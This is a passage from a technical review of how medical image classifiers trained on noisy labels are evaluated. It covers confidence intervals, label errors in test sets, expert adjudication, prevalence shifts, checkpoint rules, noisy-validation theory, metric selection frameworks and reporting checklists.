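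André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested how well such intervals work in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They took the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of outputs, and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from it and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. For accuracy, about 50 test images were enough for the intervals to contain the true value 94% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Balanced accuracy needed about three times as many images to reach the same level.

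A reliable interval can still be too wide to be useful. In a typical task, an interval 0.05 wide required about 1,000 images for balanced accuracy and more than 1,000 for AUC. With 50 test images, all the worst failures for accuracy occurred on imbalanced datasets, as did 18 of the 23 worst failures for balanced accuracy.

For most metrics, André and colleagues found the *percentile bootstrap* the most dependable way to compute confidence intervals. It draws images from the test set at random, with replacement, recalculates the metric, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. Wilson intervals did better for accuracy on test sets of fewer than about 25 images. The bootstrap converged slowly for average precision averaged over classes (mAP), so its intervals for that metric deserve extra caution. It also fails for sensitivity if a model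 detects none of the positives, because every resample then gives zero.

### Claims of superiority

Comparing two models is harder than measuring one, because the differences between them are usually small. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. Among the classification papers, the median test set had 500 images and the median gain in accuracy was 0.01, which is five images in a test set of that size. Only 13% of these papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

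A five-image lead is stronger evidence when the two models disagree on fewer images. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 45 of the 500 images, with the new model right on 25 of those and the old model on 20. The difference of 5 has a standard error of √45, or about 6.7, so there is about a 23% chance that the new model is no better. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the chance drops to about 2%.

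For each of the published papers, Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability that the top method was no better than the runner-up. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and exceeded 30% in 58% of them. Confirming a gain of 0.01 would take a test set at least eight times the median size. The papers didn't report how often their models agreed, so the researchers estimated this from a private dataset. Their conclusion held across a range of plausible values.

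Their calculation concerns accuracy, which uses every image, whereas sensitivity uses only the positives. At 5% prevalence, a test set of 500 images has only 25 positives, so each one changes sensitivity by 4 points. Confidence intervals over test images also leave out the variation between training runs, so showing that one training method beats another requires repeated runs too.

### A few wrong test labels

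A larger test set doesn't help if its labels are wrong. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 is tested on 10,000 images, 500 of them diseased. If 3% of the labels in each class flip at random, 15 diseased images get the label "healthy" and 285 healthy images get the label "diseased". The "diseased" group now has 770 images, 37% of which are healthy. The model flags about 451 of the 770, so its measured sensitivity is 0.59.

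| Measure | Correct labels | 3% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 92.1% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| AUC (assumed to be 0.97) | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Expected cost, a miss counting as 20 false alarms | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Accuracy barely changes, but the metrics that researchers add to account for the rare class change a lot. Precision stays the same only because it happens to be near 0.5, where the two kinds of label error cancel.

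Nearly all of the drop in measured sensitivity comes from the 285 healthy images labelled "diseased". An expert can remove them and bring measured sensitivity back to 0.90 by rechecking only the 770 images with that label, out of 10,000. Rechecking only the images on which a model disagrees with the label takes even less work, but it biases comparisons in that model's favour, because it corrects the label errors that lowered the model's score and misses the ones that raised it.

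Even benchmarks with a reputation for clean labels have such errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets, none of them medical. They used models' predictions to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged example to five online workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it, and about half the flagged labels were errors by this test. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets. The ImageNet validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs that researchers commonly use for testing, had 2,916 errors, or 6%.

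Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the test labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the models that agreed best with the wrong labels did worst on the corrected ones. Larger networks had learned more of the labellers' systematic mistakes. The researchers then raised the share of originally mislabelled images in the test set. Raising it by 6 percentage points was enough for the small network ResNet-18 to overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Developers whose own test data is much noisier could therefore choose the wrong model without noticing.

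### Adjudication by several experts

The usual way to get better test labels is to ask several experts. If three readers each make independent mistakes on 10% of images, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. This is a large improvement, but it is still close to the error rate in the table above, which reduced measured sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.59.

Voting can also make labels less accurate. If an image misleads each of three readers 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. In *adjudication*, the readers first label the image independently, then those who disagree discuss it until they reach a consensus, or a senior expert decides. This works well for oversights, since a reader who missed a small lesion can recognise it once a colleague points it out. But adjudication can't supply information that the image lacks, and getting that information may require a biopsy or a later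 scan.

A consensus label can hide how unsure the experts were. The radiologists who labelled CheXpert's test set could mark a finding as present, likely, unlikely or absent. Ma and colleagues report that "likely" is then converted to positive and "unlikely" to negative. As a result, a model that predicts a finding is absent when the radiologists rated it only "likely" loses as much credit as one that misses an obvious effusion.

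### Scoring against uncertain labels

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) objects that AUC and F1 presuppose a correct expert label for every case. One alternative is to keep the experts' disagreement in the evaluation. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues do this for dermatology in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023, revised 2025). They start from the ranked lists of possible diagnoses that several dermatologists gave for each case, and use them to estimate a distribution over the probabilities of the conditions. They then draw many plausible sets of probabilities from this distribution, score the model against each set and average the results. They conclude that the standard practice of reducing all the opinions to one label makes models look better than they are.

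Suppose the experts' favourite diagnosis has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 lesions and a 65% chance on each of another 40. A model that always gives the favourite diagnosis scores 100% against labels that record only that diagnosis, but its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 65% = 83%. The 65% is the weak point of this calculation, because three opinions on a case don't determine it without assumptions about how reliable the experts are.

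*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when labels are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. Reporting results separately for each level of agreement can show this. Rikhye and colleagues (2024) reported theirs this way in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. The table shows how often the reference diagnosis was among the first three suggestions in the larger of their two datasets.

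| Panel of three dermatologists | AI | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| All disagreed | 63.0% | 61.6% |

On a test set restricted to unanimous cases, the AI would score 10 points below the dermatologists, while on the other cases the two would tie. The tie may be partly due to the reference labels, which are least trustworthy where the panel disagreed. In the smaller dataset, the dermatologists led at every level of agreement, although their lead fell from 23 points to 11.

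Limiting a test set to cases with complete expert labels can change what the test measures. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the photographs good enough to grade in 318 cases, but the researchers could reconstruct which dermatologist gave which diagnoses in only 78 of these. Those 78 had more possible diagnoses and lower expert confidence than the other 240, so they formed a harder test. With 78 cases, an accuracy of 75% also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

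*A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (Randall and Heisenberg, 2026) proposes a method called ARLA for *segmentation*, in which a model marks a region of an image pixel by pixel. ARLA lays the same grid over the label and the prediction, and counts a square as positive if the share of positive pixels in it reaches a chosen threshold. It then computes the usual metrics on squares instead of pixels. On a flood map whose annotators had left out areas under cloud, this raised a model's measured precision from 0.52 to 0.80.

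Only part of that increase comes from correcting for label errors. In the flood example, each square covered 256 × 256 pixels and counted as flooded if at least 2.5% of them were. Flooded squares are easier to find than flooded pixels, and positives are more common among squares, so precision would probably rise even with perfect labels. In two small examples with corrected labels, ARLA came within 0.03 of the true precision, which is better evidence for the method. ARLA doesn't transfer to classification, where each image has a single label and there is nothing to aggregate.

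### Using the model where the disease is rarer

Even a perfectly labelled test set may have a different share of positives than the clinic does. Measures calculated within each class, such as sensitivity and specificity, still apply in the clinic if the patients in each class are similar in both places. Other measures need to be recalculated using the clinic's share of positives. The table shows these recalculated values for the model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

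| Measure | Test set, 50% diseased | Clinic, 5% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 95% | 49% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Expected cost, a miss counting as 20 false alarms | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Two-class AUC also carries over to the clinic, but MCC and net benefit must be recalculated with the clinic's class shares. With several classes, the new accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, weighted by those shares.

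Recalculating average precision requires the individual scores. Each negative gets a weight equal to the clinic's ratio of negatives to positives divided by the test set's ratio. In the seven-image example, with four negatives and three positives, each negative's weight at 5% prevalence is 19/(4/3) = 14.25. Precision at the three positives becomes 1, 0.12 and 0.10, and average precision drops from 0.76 to 0.41.

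These conversions carry over the uncertainty in their inputs and can enlarge it. If the specificity of 0.95 comes from 100 healthy test images, its interval runs from 0.89 to 0.98. At 5% prevalence, the corresponding precision ranges from 30% to 69%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly.

Predicted probabilities need correcting too. If a model is calibrated at 50% prevalence, its odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) must be multiplied by 0.05/0.95 for the clinic. A score of 0.70 then means a risk of 11%. The best threshold on the score rises. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, a doctor should act once the risk reaches 4.8%, which corresponds to a score of 0.49 from this model.

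Wrong test labels make measured sensitivity depend on prevalence. With 3% of labels flipped, the same model has a measured sensitivity of 0.87 on the balanced test set and 0.59 at 5% prevalence. A developer who saw both figures might attribute the drop to the clinic's patients, although it came entirely from the wrong labels.

### Best epoch, last epoch or noisy validation

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. As networks often learn the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones, the choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice of method. Ma and colleagues report three versions of each result in LNMBench:

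- *Best epoch*: the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training.
- *Last epochs*: the average test accuracy over the final five epochs.
- *Noisy validation*: test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out images whose labels are as noisy as the training labels.

With 50% symmetric noise on PathMNIST, plain training scores 93.8%, 52.3% or 93.0%, respectively. We would conclude from the second figure that the noise ruined the model, and from the other two that it did little harm and that stopping training at the right time was enough. The next table shows results with 50% instance-dependent noise.

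| Method | PathMNIST: best | noisy validation | last | DermaMNIST: best | noisy validation | last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% | 69.6% | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| SCE | 90.4% | 90.4% | 56.2% | 71.5% | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Co-teaching | 91.9% | 89.6% | 86.5% | 70.1% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| DivideMix | 92.3% | 88.4% | 82.4% | 66.9% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| DISC | 86.8% | 84.1% | 82.1% | 72.0% | 68.7% | 68.2% |

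On PathMNIST, the best method in the benchmark changes with the checkpoint rule: DivideMix wins at the best epoch, SCE with noisy validation, and Co-teaching at the end of training. On DermaMNIST, Co-teaching leads plain training by 10 points at the end of training but by less than half a point at the best epoch, and it falls slightly behind with noisy validation. Most of its lead came from resisting the memorisation of labels late in training, which early stopping also does. With noisy validation, all five methods are within two points of the 67% accuracy that a model would get by calling every lesion a mole.

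The rule for choosing a checkpoint also changes the conclusion when the labelling errors are real. On the DRTiD retinal photographs, SCE beat plain training by 56.0% to 46.4% over the last epochs. When the checkpoint was chosen on a noisy validation set, plain training reached 59.4% and beat all ten noisy-label methods, including SCE at 55.1%.

Best-epoch accuracy is the least realistic of the three, because it uses the test labels to choose the model. On DermaMNIST's 2,005 test images, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about one point, so the highest accuracy across many epochs is partly luck. Recall on the 23 or so dermatofibromas has a standard error of about 10 points, so choosing the best epoch for that class could inflate its recall badly. Last-epoch accuracy avoids this problem, but it depends on how long the researchers happened to train the model.

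Noisy validation is the only one of these rules that a developer without clean labels can use to find a good stopping point, and it sometimes fails. On CheXpert, plain training scored 34.3% at the checkpoint chosen this way, compared with 37.1% at the end of training and 43.1% at the best epoch. Software labelled the training and validation images, while radiologists labelled the test images, so validation probably favoured checkpoints that had learned the software's mistakes.

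Some of LNMBench's figures are inconsistent. On BloodMNIST with 50% noise, the table lists DivideMix at 90.5% with noisy validation but 85.0% at its best epoch, which is impossible because no epoch can score higher than the best one. The large differences above don't depend on such entries, but differences of a point or two may.

### A theorem about noisy validation

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that accuracy on noisy data can identify the best classifier. The theorem has three premises:

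1. The noise is class-conditional.
2. The transition matrix T has a dominant diagonal, meaning that for each true class, the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one.
3. The classifiers under consideration include a perfect one, which gets every case right.

Under these conditions, the perfect classifier has the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels, which is one minus the noise rate. The proof is short. If C_ij is the chance that a classifier assigns class j to a case of true class i, then

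noisy accuracy = Σ_i (share of class i) × Σ_j C_ij × T_ij.

For each true class, the inner sum is a weighted average of the entries in one row of T. It is largest when all the weight falls on the biggest entry, T_ii, which happens when the classifier is always right. Chen and colleagues also bound how far a classifier can be from perfect:

1 − clean accuracy ≤ (highest noisy accuracy − its noisy accuracy) / (smallest gap T_ii − T_ij).

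Suppose 30% of diseased cases and 5% of healthy ones have the wrong label. The gap between the shares of correct and incorrect labels is smaller for diseased cases, at 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A classifier whose accuracy on the noisy labels is within 0.02 of the highest possible therefore misclassifies at most 0.02 / 0.40 = 5% of cases, so its clean accuracy is at least 95%.

The theorem does not guarantee that noisy accuracy ranks imperfect classifiers correctly. With the same noise, take 1,000 cases, 100 of them diseased, and two invented models:

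| | Misses | False alarms | Clean accuracy | Expected noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 0 | 0 | 100% | 92.5% |
| Model F | 60 | 0 | 94% | 90.1% |
| Model G | 0 | 40 | 96% | 88.9% |

Noisy validation selects the perfect classifier if it is available, but between F and G it selects F, which is less accurate and misses 60 patients. Each miss lowers expected noisy accuracy by only 0.04 points, compared with 0.09 for each false alarm, because many diseased cases are labeled "healthy".

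Chen and colleagues treat cases whose true class remains uncertain even with full knowledge of the image as a trivial exception. In medicine such cases are common, and no classifier can be perfect on them. The 1,000 cases in the section on thresholds, with 40% of positives mislabelled, met the first two premises but violated the third. A threshold of 0.5 scored higher than 0.3 on those noisy labels, although its true accuracy was 8 points lower.

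The limited size of the validation set adds a further margin of error. For a single classifier and 1,000 noisy validation cases, the measured accuracy overstates the true noisy accuracy by more than 0.048 at most 1% of the time. Choosing among 200 epochs raises this margin to 0.070 at the same confidence, under the standard extension of the bound. Dividing by the gap of 0.40 gives a margin of 18 points of clean accuracy, so the guarantee is loose even when its premises hold.

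Their experimental results were much better than the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, choosing the epoch by accuracy on 5,000 noisy images raised the accuracy of plain training from 74.2% to 90.1%. On Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors, they compared a validation set of 14,000 clean images with one of 14,000 noisy images. Plain training reached 69.0% with the clean set and 69.1% with the noisy one, while DivideMix reached 74.7% and 74.2%.

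### Noisy Early Stopping

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* addresses the practical case, in which a developer must choose from a given collection of imperfect models. Under symmetric noise at rate η with c classes,

noisy error = η + (1 − cη/(c − 1)) × clean error.

If the bracket is positive, the model with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. The paper proves that symmetric noise is the only kind for which this holds for every collection of models and every dataset.

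Other noise may be *class-preserving*, meaning that it leaves each case's most likely class unchanged. If it is, and the collection contains the best achievable classifier, that classifier also has the lowest noisy error, by the result mentioned in the section on thresholds. The noise in the threshold example is not class-preserving. A case with a 60% chance of disease has only a 36% chance of a positive label, so its most likely label is "healthy".

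The paper illustrates the danger of selecting a model by noisy accuracy with decision trees trained on data in which 42% of labels had changed to one particular wrong class. Choosing tree depth this way gave a clean accuracy 18 points below the best available. For a neural network trained on the same data, however, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at nearly the same epoch.

Early stopping with noisy validation also worked well for neural networks in most of the other experiments. These used ten noisy versions of standard datasets and six loss functions, and training stopped after ten epochs without improvement on the validation set. On MNIST with symmetric noise, plain training ended at 34.2% accuracy without early stopping, 88.4% with noisy validation and 88.3% with clean validation. Across all settings, noisy validation matched or beat clean validation 93% of the time and beat training to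 the end 75% of the time. The results of noisy and clean validation diverged as soon as the noise was no longer class-preserving.

The 93% is somewhat generous, because it counts a match whenever the ranges of one standard deviation over three runs overlap. In one setting, noisy validation averaged 53.9% and clean validation 75.1%, but the noisy validation results varied so much between runs that the pair still counts as a match. Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, all six loss functions did better when training ran to the end than when it stopped early, even if clean validation chose the stopping point. The paper has no theoretical explanation for why noisy validation works so well with asymmetric noise, and none of its datasets is medical.

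With 20% symmetric noise, noisy accuracy ranks models exactly as clean accuracy does, so if clean accuracy ranks the wrong model first, as it can for a rare disease, noisy accuracy does too. Of the three models in the section on rare classes, A finds 80% of the diseased cases, B finds none and C finds 20%. If they were three checkpoints from one training run, their expected noisy accuracies would be 76.6%, 77.0% and 77.3%, so the developer would keep C. Balanced accuracy on the same noisy labels is highest for A, as that section showed, and with 2,000 validation images, A's lead over C on this metric would be about four times its standard error.

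## What studies report, and what a sufficient report contains

Wei and colleagues recorded how each of the 60 medical studies in their review tested its model. Counting the entries in their table gives:

| Method of evaluation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Trained on labels that were already noisy, tested on verified ones | 32 |
| Added errors to the training labels and treated the originals as correct | 18 |
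| Did both | 2 |
| Trained and tested on the same dataset, or no method listed | 8 |

More than half of the studies therefore had verified test labels. The review lists accuracy, AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve and F1 as the usual metrics, but doesn't count how many studies used each, so we can't tell from it how often studies reported only accuracy. Many of the datasets were small. At least six of the imaging studies had fewer than 1,000 cases, and the smallest of these had 165.

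Wei and colleagues also advise researchers who add artificial errors to keep the share of positive labels constant, so that they don't confuse the effect of wrong labels with that of a changed class balance. At 5% prevalence, a researcher who flips 20% of the diseased cases should then flip only about 1% of the healthy ones. This leaves 80% of the "diseased" labels correct, compared with only 17% when 20% of both classes flip, as in the earlier example. Because "20% noise" could describe either of these very different problems, a report needs to give the flip rate for each class.

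### Accuracy in the text, AUC in the appendix

In *Sample selection with noise rate estimation in noise learning*, Li and Tarroni (2024) proposed a method that estimates the noise rate from the distribution of losses and then drops the examples with the highest losses. They compared it with plain training and seven other methods on six medical datasets. They followed good practice in some respects, keeping the test labels clean and reporting the mean and standard deviation of three runs at the last epoch. Accuracy is their main metric, and F1 and AUC appear in an appendix.

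One of Li and Tarroni's datasets, VesselMNIST3D, has 1,694 scans of normal arteries and 215 of aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can burst). If the test set has the same mix, always answering "normal" is 88.7% accurate. None of the nine methods reached that figure at noise rates of 20% and above. Li and Tarroni emphasise that their method beat the second-best by more than 10 points at high noise. It did so at 40% noise (83.2% against 73.1%), but both accuracies are below the 88.7% from always answering "normal".

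The F1 scores in the appendix don't resolve the problem. Plain training at 40% noise has an accuracy of 62.8% and a listed F1 of 69.6%. At that accuracy, F1 for the aneurysm class can't exceed 38%, so the listed figure is probably an average over both classes, weighted by their size. Such an average would lie between 68% and 70% whether the model found all or none of the aneurysms. A model that always answered "normal" would score 83.4% on this average, slightly more than Li and Tarroni's method at 40% noise. At 20% noise, their method's accuracy and F1 imply that it found roughly 30% of the aneurysms, which a column of sensitivities would have shown directly.

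Their chest X-ray experiment shows why AUC belongs in the main results. They built noisy pneumonia labels by counting every report of "consolidation" or "infiltration" as pneumonia, which made about 40% of the labels wrong. The accuracy of plain training fell from 80.0% to 59.2%. Many of the wrong labels are probably positive labels on images without pneumonia, and such errors push the model's scores up. A higher threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but accuracy alone can't show how much.

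Other studies, such as the NVUM study of chest X-rays described earlier, lead with AUC. Custom seems to explain much of the difference. Li and Tarroni describe an earlier chest X-ray study that reports its gain in AUC (up to 0.08) and an earlier skin-lesion study that reports its gain in accuracy (2% to 10%). When a study gives only AUC, readers can't tell how many patients the model would miss at a given threshold.

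Custom also influences which metrics competitions use. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, asked the organisers of 138 biomedical imaging competitions held between 2018 and 2022 why they had chosen their metrics. In 24% of the competitions, the organisers chose them because they were common practice. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers found 97 different metrics in about 15 years of such competitions.

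Errors can spread in the same way. In 2018, a well-known competition on outlining cells introduced a "mean average precision" that replaced precision, TP/(TP + FP), with TP/(TP + FP + FN). Influential later papers adopted the name and the formula. For the first confusion matrix in this report, precision is 64% and the altered formula gives 55%.

### Deriving metrics from the problem

Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, propose choosing metrics from the properties of the problem instead. Users first fill in a "problem fingerprint", a list of facts such as whether some errors are worse than others and whether the test set has the same class mix as the target population. Decision trees then lead from those facts to a set of metrics. For classifying whole images, there are four steps:

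1. Choose a metric that covers all classes at once. If errors differ in severity and their costs are known, this is expected cost. Otherwise it is accuracy, balanced accuracy or MCC.
2. Add a metric for each class separately, because an overall figure can hide a class that the model never recognises.
3. Add a metric that doesn't depend on one threshold, normally AUC. Average precision can be more suitable when the positive class is rare.
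4. Add a calibration metric if anyone will read the scores as probabilities.

Plain accuracy is recommended only when all errors are equally serious, the test set has the same class proportions as the target population, and the evaluator does not want to compensate for unequal class sizes.

The choice of metric can change the verdict on a model. In one of the paper's examples, a model finds 10 of 11 diseased patients and raises 100 false alarms among 10,100 healthy people. Its balanced accuracy of 0.95 looks nearly perfect, while its MCC is 0.29. If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, its expected cost is 9.2 times that of flagging nobody, which makes it look useless. But the model is worth using if a miss is worse than 10 false alarms. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the model's expected cost is 45% lower than that of flagging nobody.

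Maier-Hein and colleagues based their recommendations on agreement among 73 experts, reached through five workshops and nine surveys. In the final vote, no more than 7% of the experts disagreed with any component. This is evidence that the experts agreed, but not that the recommendations improve outcomes, and Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists for measuring whether one set of metrics is better than another. They also treated the handling of reference labels on which observers disagree as outside their scope, so anyone working with noisy labels has to add that part.

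### A screening example

Suppose a hospital wants to screen for a disease with 2% prevalence, and its doctors consider a miss as bad as 20 false alarms. The training labels come from software that reads old reports. The software misses 30% of the diseased patients and labels 5% of the healthy ones as diseased, so 78% of the "diseased" labels are wrong.

| Property of the problem | Answer here | Consequence |
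|---|---|---|
| Are some errors worse than others? | Yes, and the price is roughly known | Expected cost or net benefit as the main metric |
| Does the test set match the target population? | Yes, 10,000 consecutive patients | Precision and cost apply without conversion |
| How will the hospital turn scores into decisions? | By a threshold based on the price | The scores must be calibrated, or the threshold must come from verified data |
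| Is the positive class rare? | Yes | Sensitivity and precision alongside AUC |
| Are the labels reliable? (not part of the framework's choice of classification metrics) | No | Experts must verify the validation and test labels |

The noisy labels affect the third and fifth rows most. Maier-Hein and colleagues say that a cost-based threshold, here 1/21 or 0.048, can be applied directly if the scores are calibrated, but here they aren't. As shown earlier, wrong labels on 5% of healthy patients are enough to lift every score above that threshold, so the hospital would flag everyone. If the test labels contained the same errors, false alarms would lower the measured cost.

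The table below compares two invented models, H and J, on verified test labels. It shows each model at the default threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold chosen on separate verified data.

| | H at 0.5 | J at 0.5 | H, chosen threshold | J, chosen threshold | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses (of 200) | 120 | 150 | 30 | 60 | 200 |
| False alarms | 49 | 10 | 686 | 490 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.3% | 98.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
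| Precision | 62% | 83% | 20% | 22% | none flagged |
| Cost at r = 20 | 0.245 | 0.301 | 0.129 | 0.169 | 0.400 |

Accuracy is higher for J than for H at both thresholds, and higher at the default threshold than at the chosen one. By expected cost, H is better at both thresholds, and the chosen threshold is better than the default. At the chosen thresholds, H is the better model whenever a miss counts as more than about 6.5 false alarms, so the doctors don't need to be sure about their figure of 20. The 95% intervals for sensitivity are 79% to 89% for H and 63% to 76% for J, so the difference on these patients is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital should still look at precision before it buys H, because four in five of the patients H flags will be healthy and somebody has to examine them.

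### Where the guides disagree

Two checklists set out what medical studies should disclose, though neither prescribes a single metric. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers clinical prediction models. Under it, authors should name and justify their performance measures, explain how they chose any threshold, and give confidence intervals, including for important patient groups. Under CLAIM, which covers AI in medical imaging, authors should report how they obtained their reference labels, who the annotators were, and how much the annotators disagreed. CLAIM's items on labels are more important for a study of noisy labels, because every score depends on the reference labels.

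Van Calster and colleagues are more prescriptive. Their 2024 review of performance measures treats four things as essential: AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. They reject F1 and average precision for the reasons given earlier, while Metrics Reloaded keeps both among its options. Van Calster and his co-author Gary Collins were both members of the Metrics Reloaded consortium, so the disagreement isn't simply between two camps.

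The guides also differ over whether to evaluate decisions at a fixed threshold. Maier-Hein and colleagues leave the choice to the user. They report that several clinical initiatives argue against a fixed threshold because researchers tend to tune it too closely to one dataset, and it may not suit a hospital with a different prevalence or different costs. One paper they cite calls turning risks into yes-or-no answers "dichotomania". But they also warn that metrics that average over thresholds can overstate how well a model will perform, because in practice nobody may find the right threshold.

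Which metrics a report needs depends largely on what the evaluation is for. A competition that ranks programs by the classes they output needs a metric computed from those classes. A doctor using a risk model needs trustworthy probabilities and can choose a threshold for each patient. Research on noisy labels needs both kinds of evidence, since wrong labels can separately damage a model's ranking of cases, its probabilities and its threshold. AUC, a calibration plot and the misclassification cost at a threshold chosen on verified data cover all three, and this set is close to Van Calster and colleagues' list.

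### Malware and very low false-alarm rates

Malware researchers, by contrast, often report the share of malicious files that a detector finds at a false positive rate of 1%, 0.1% or less. Their training labels are noisy too, because they usually combine the verdicts of several antivirus programs, and those verdicts disagree and change over time.

The rate is low because there are so many harmless files. Suppose a company scans a million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones a day. At a false positive rate of 1%, its staff get 10,000 false alarms, far more than they can investigate. At 0.1% they get 1,000, and if the detector still finds 90% of the malware, almost half of its alarms are real. A detector's performance at a false positive rate of 10% is irrelevant to this company, so AUC is a poor guide. Fraud detection is similar, with few investigators and many honest transactions. Undiscovered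 fraud also stays in the data labeled "legitimate".

Wrong test labels especially distort detection rates measured at a low false positive rate. Suppose a test set has 100,000 files labelled harmless, but 200 of them are malware that no antivirus program had recognised. A detector that finds 90% of malware at a true false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 100 harmless files and 180 mislabelled ones, so its measured false positive rate would be 0.28%. To bring the measured rate down to 0.1%, the researchers would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would appear to find less malware than it does at a true rate of 0.1%. Rechecking the "harmless" files that each detector scores highest would remove most of this error, and doing so for every detector would keep the comparison fair.

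This measure is the same as sensitivity at a fixed specificity, described earlier for clinics. Medical screening programmes can usually tolerate a higher false-positive rate, because a hospital examines thousands of people rather than millions of files.

### Choosing the flattering metric

One objection to reporting more metrics is that it gives authors more chances to find one that favours their method. If two methods are equally good, the new one will be ahead on any given metric about half the time. With five independent metrics, it will be ahead on at least one 97% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem.

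Authors who report a single metric can still choose it after seeing the results, and readers can't tell whether they did. Naming the main metric in advance is a better remedy. Maier-Hein and colleagues separate primary metrics, which determine the ranking in a comparison, from secondary metrics, which only add information. They also advise against including closely related metrics in a ranking, because that counts the same strength twice.

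In the screening example, the hospital could state in writing before testing that it will compare models by expected cost at r = 20, choose the threshold and checkpoint on verified validation data, and average the result over five training runs. All other results would be secondary. The statement should include the checkpoint rule because LNMBench showed that changing it can change which model wins. The commitment is only convincing if outsiders can check it, for instance in a dated public protocol or a competition's published rules.

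A metric named in advance can still be a poor one. If the hospital had committed to accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, it would have chosen model J honestly and missed 150 of 200 patients. Publishing the confusion matrix partly protects against this, because readers can use the four counts to calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1, MCC or a total that weights false positives and false negatives as they choose.

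### What to report

| Item | Question it answers | Failure it exposes | Its own blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the test labels, and how often annotators disagreed | Can readers trust the scores? | A model that gains credit for repeating the annotators' mistakes | Experts can agree and still be wrong |
| Flip rate of the training labels for each class, if known | What kind of noise did the method face? | A method that has only met symmetric noise | Rates don't show whether errors fall on ambiguous images |
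| Number of test cases per class, and prevalence in the test set and in use | Will the figures carry over to the clinic? | Precision inflated by an enriched test set | Patients within a class may also differ |
| Accuracy, next to that of always choosing the commonest class | What share of decisions is right? | A network that has memorised wrong labels, if classes are similar in size | Rare classes barely affect it |
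| Confusion matrix at a threshold chosen on separate data | What would the model actually decide? | A misplaced threshold | It describes one threshold only |
| Recall for each class and important patient group, with intervals | Whom does the model miss? | A rare disease that the model never finds | It ignores false alarms, and small groups give wide intervals |
| AUC, or sensitivity at an affordable false-alarm rate | Does the model rank diseased patients above healthy ones? | Poor ranking that no threshold can repair | AUC ignores wrong probabilities, and a single point on the curve ignores the rest |
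| Precision at the chosen threshold | How many alarms are real? | A flood of false alarms when the disease is rare | It changes with prevalence and ignores missed patients |
| Expected cost or net benefit over a range of prices | Is the model better than treating everyone or nobody? | Few errors overall, but many of the expensive kind | People must set the prices, and a few wrong test labels can reverse the ranking |
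| Calibration plot, with the signed gap between confidence and accuracy | Do the probabilities mean what they say? | Scores that noisy labels have shifted or compressed | Giving every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated and useless |
| Checkpoint rule, number of training runs and their spread | Would the result recur? | A lucky epoch or a lucky run | Repeated runs on one dataset don't represent other hospitals |
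| Main metric and threshold rule, with the date the authors fixed them | Did the authors choose the metric after seeing the results? | A flattering metric picked from many | Authors can commit in advance to an unsuitable metric |
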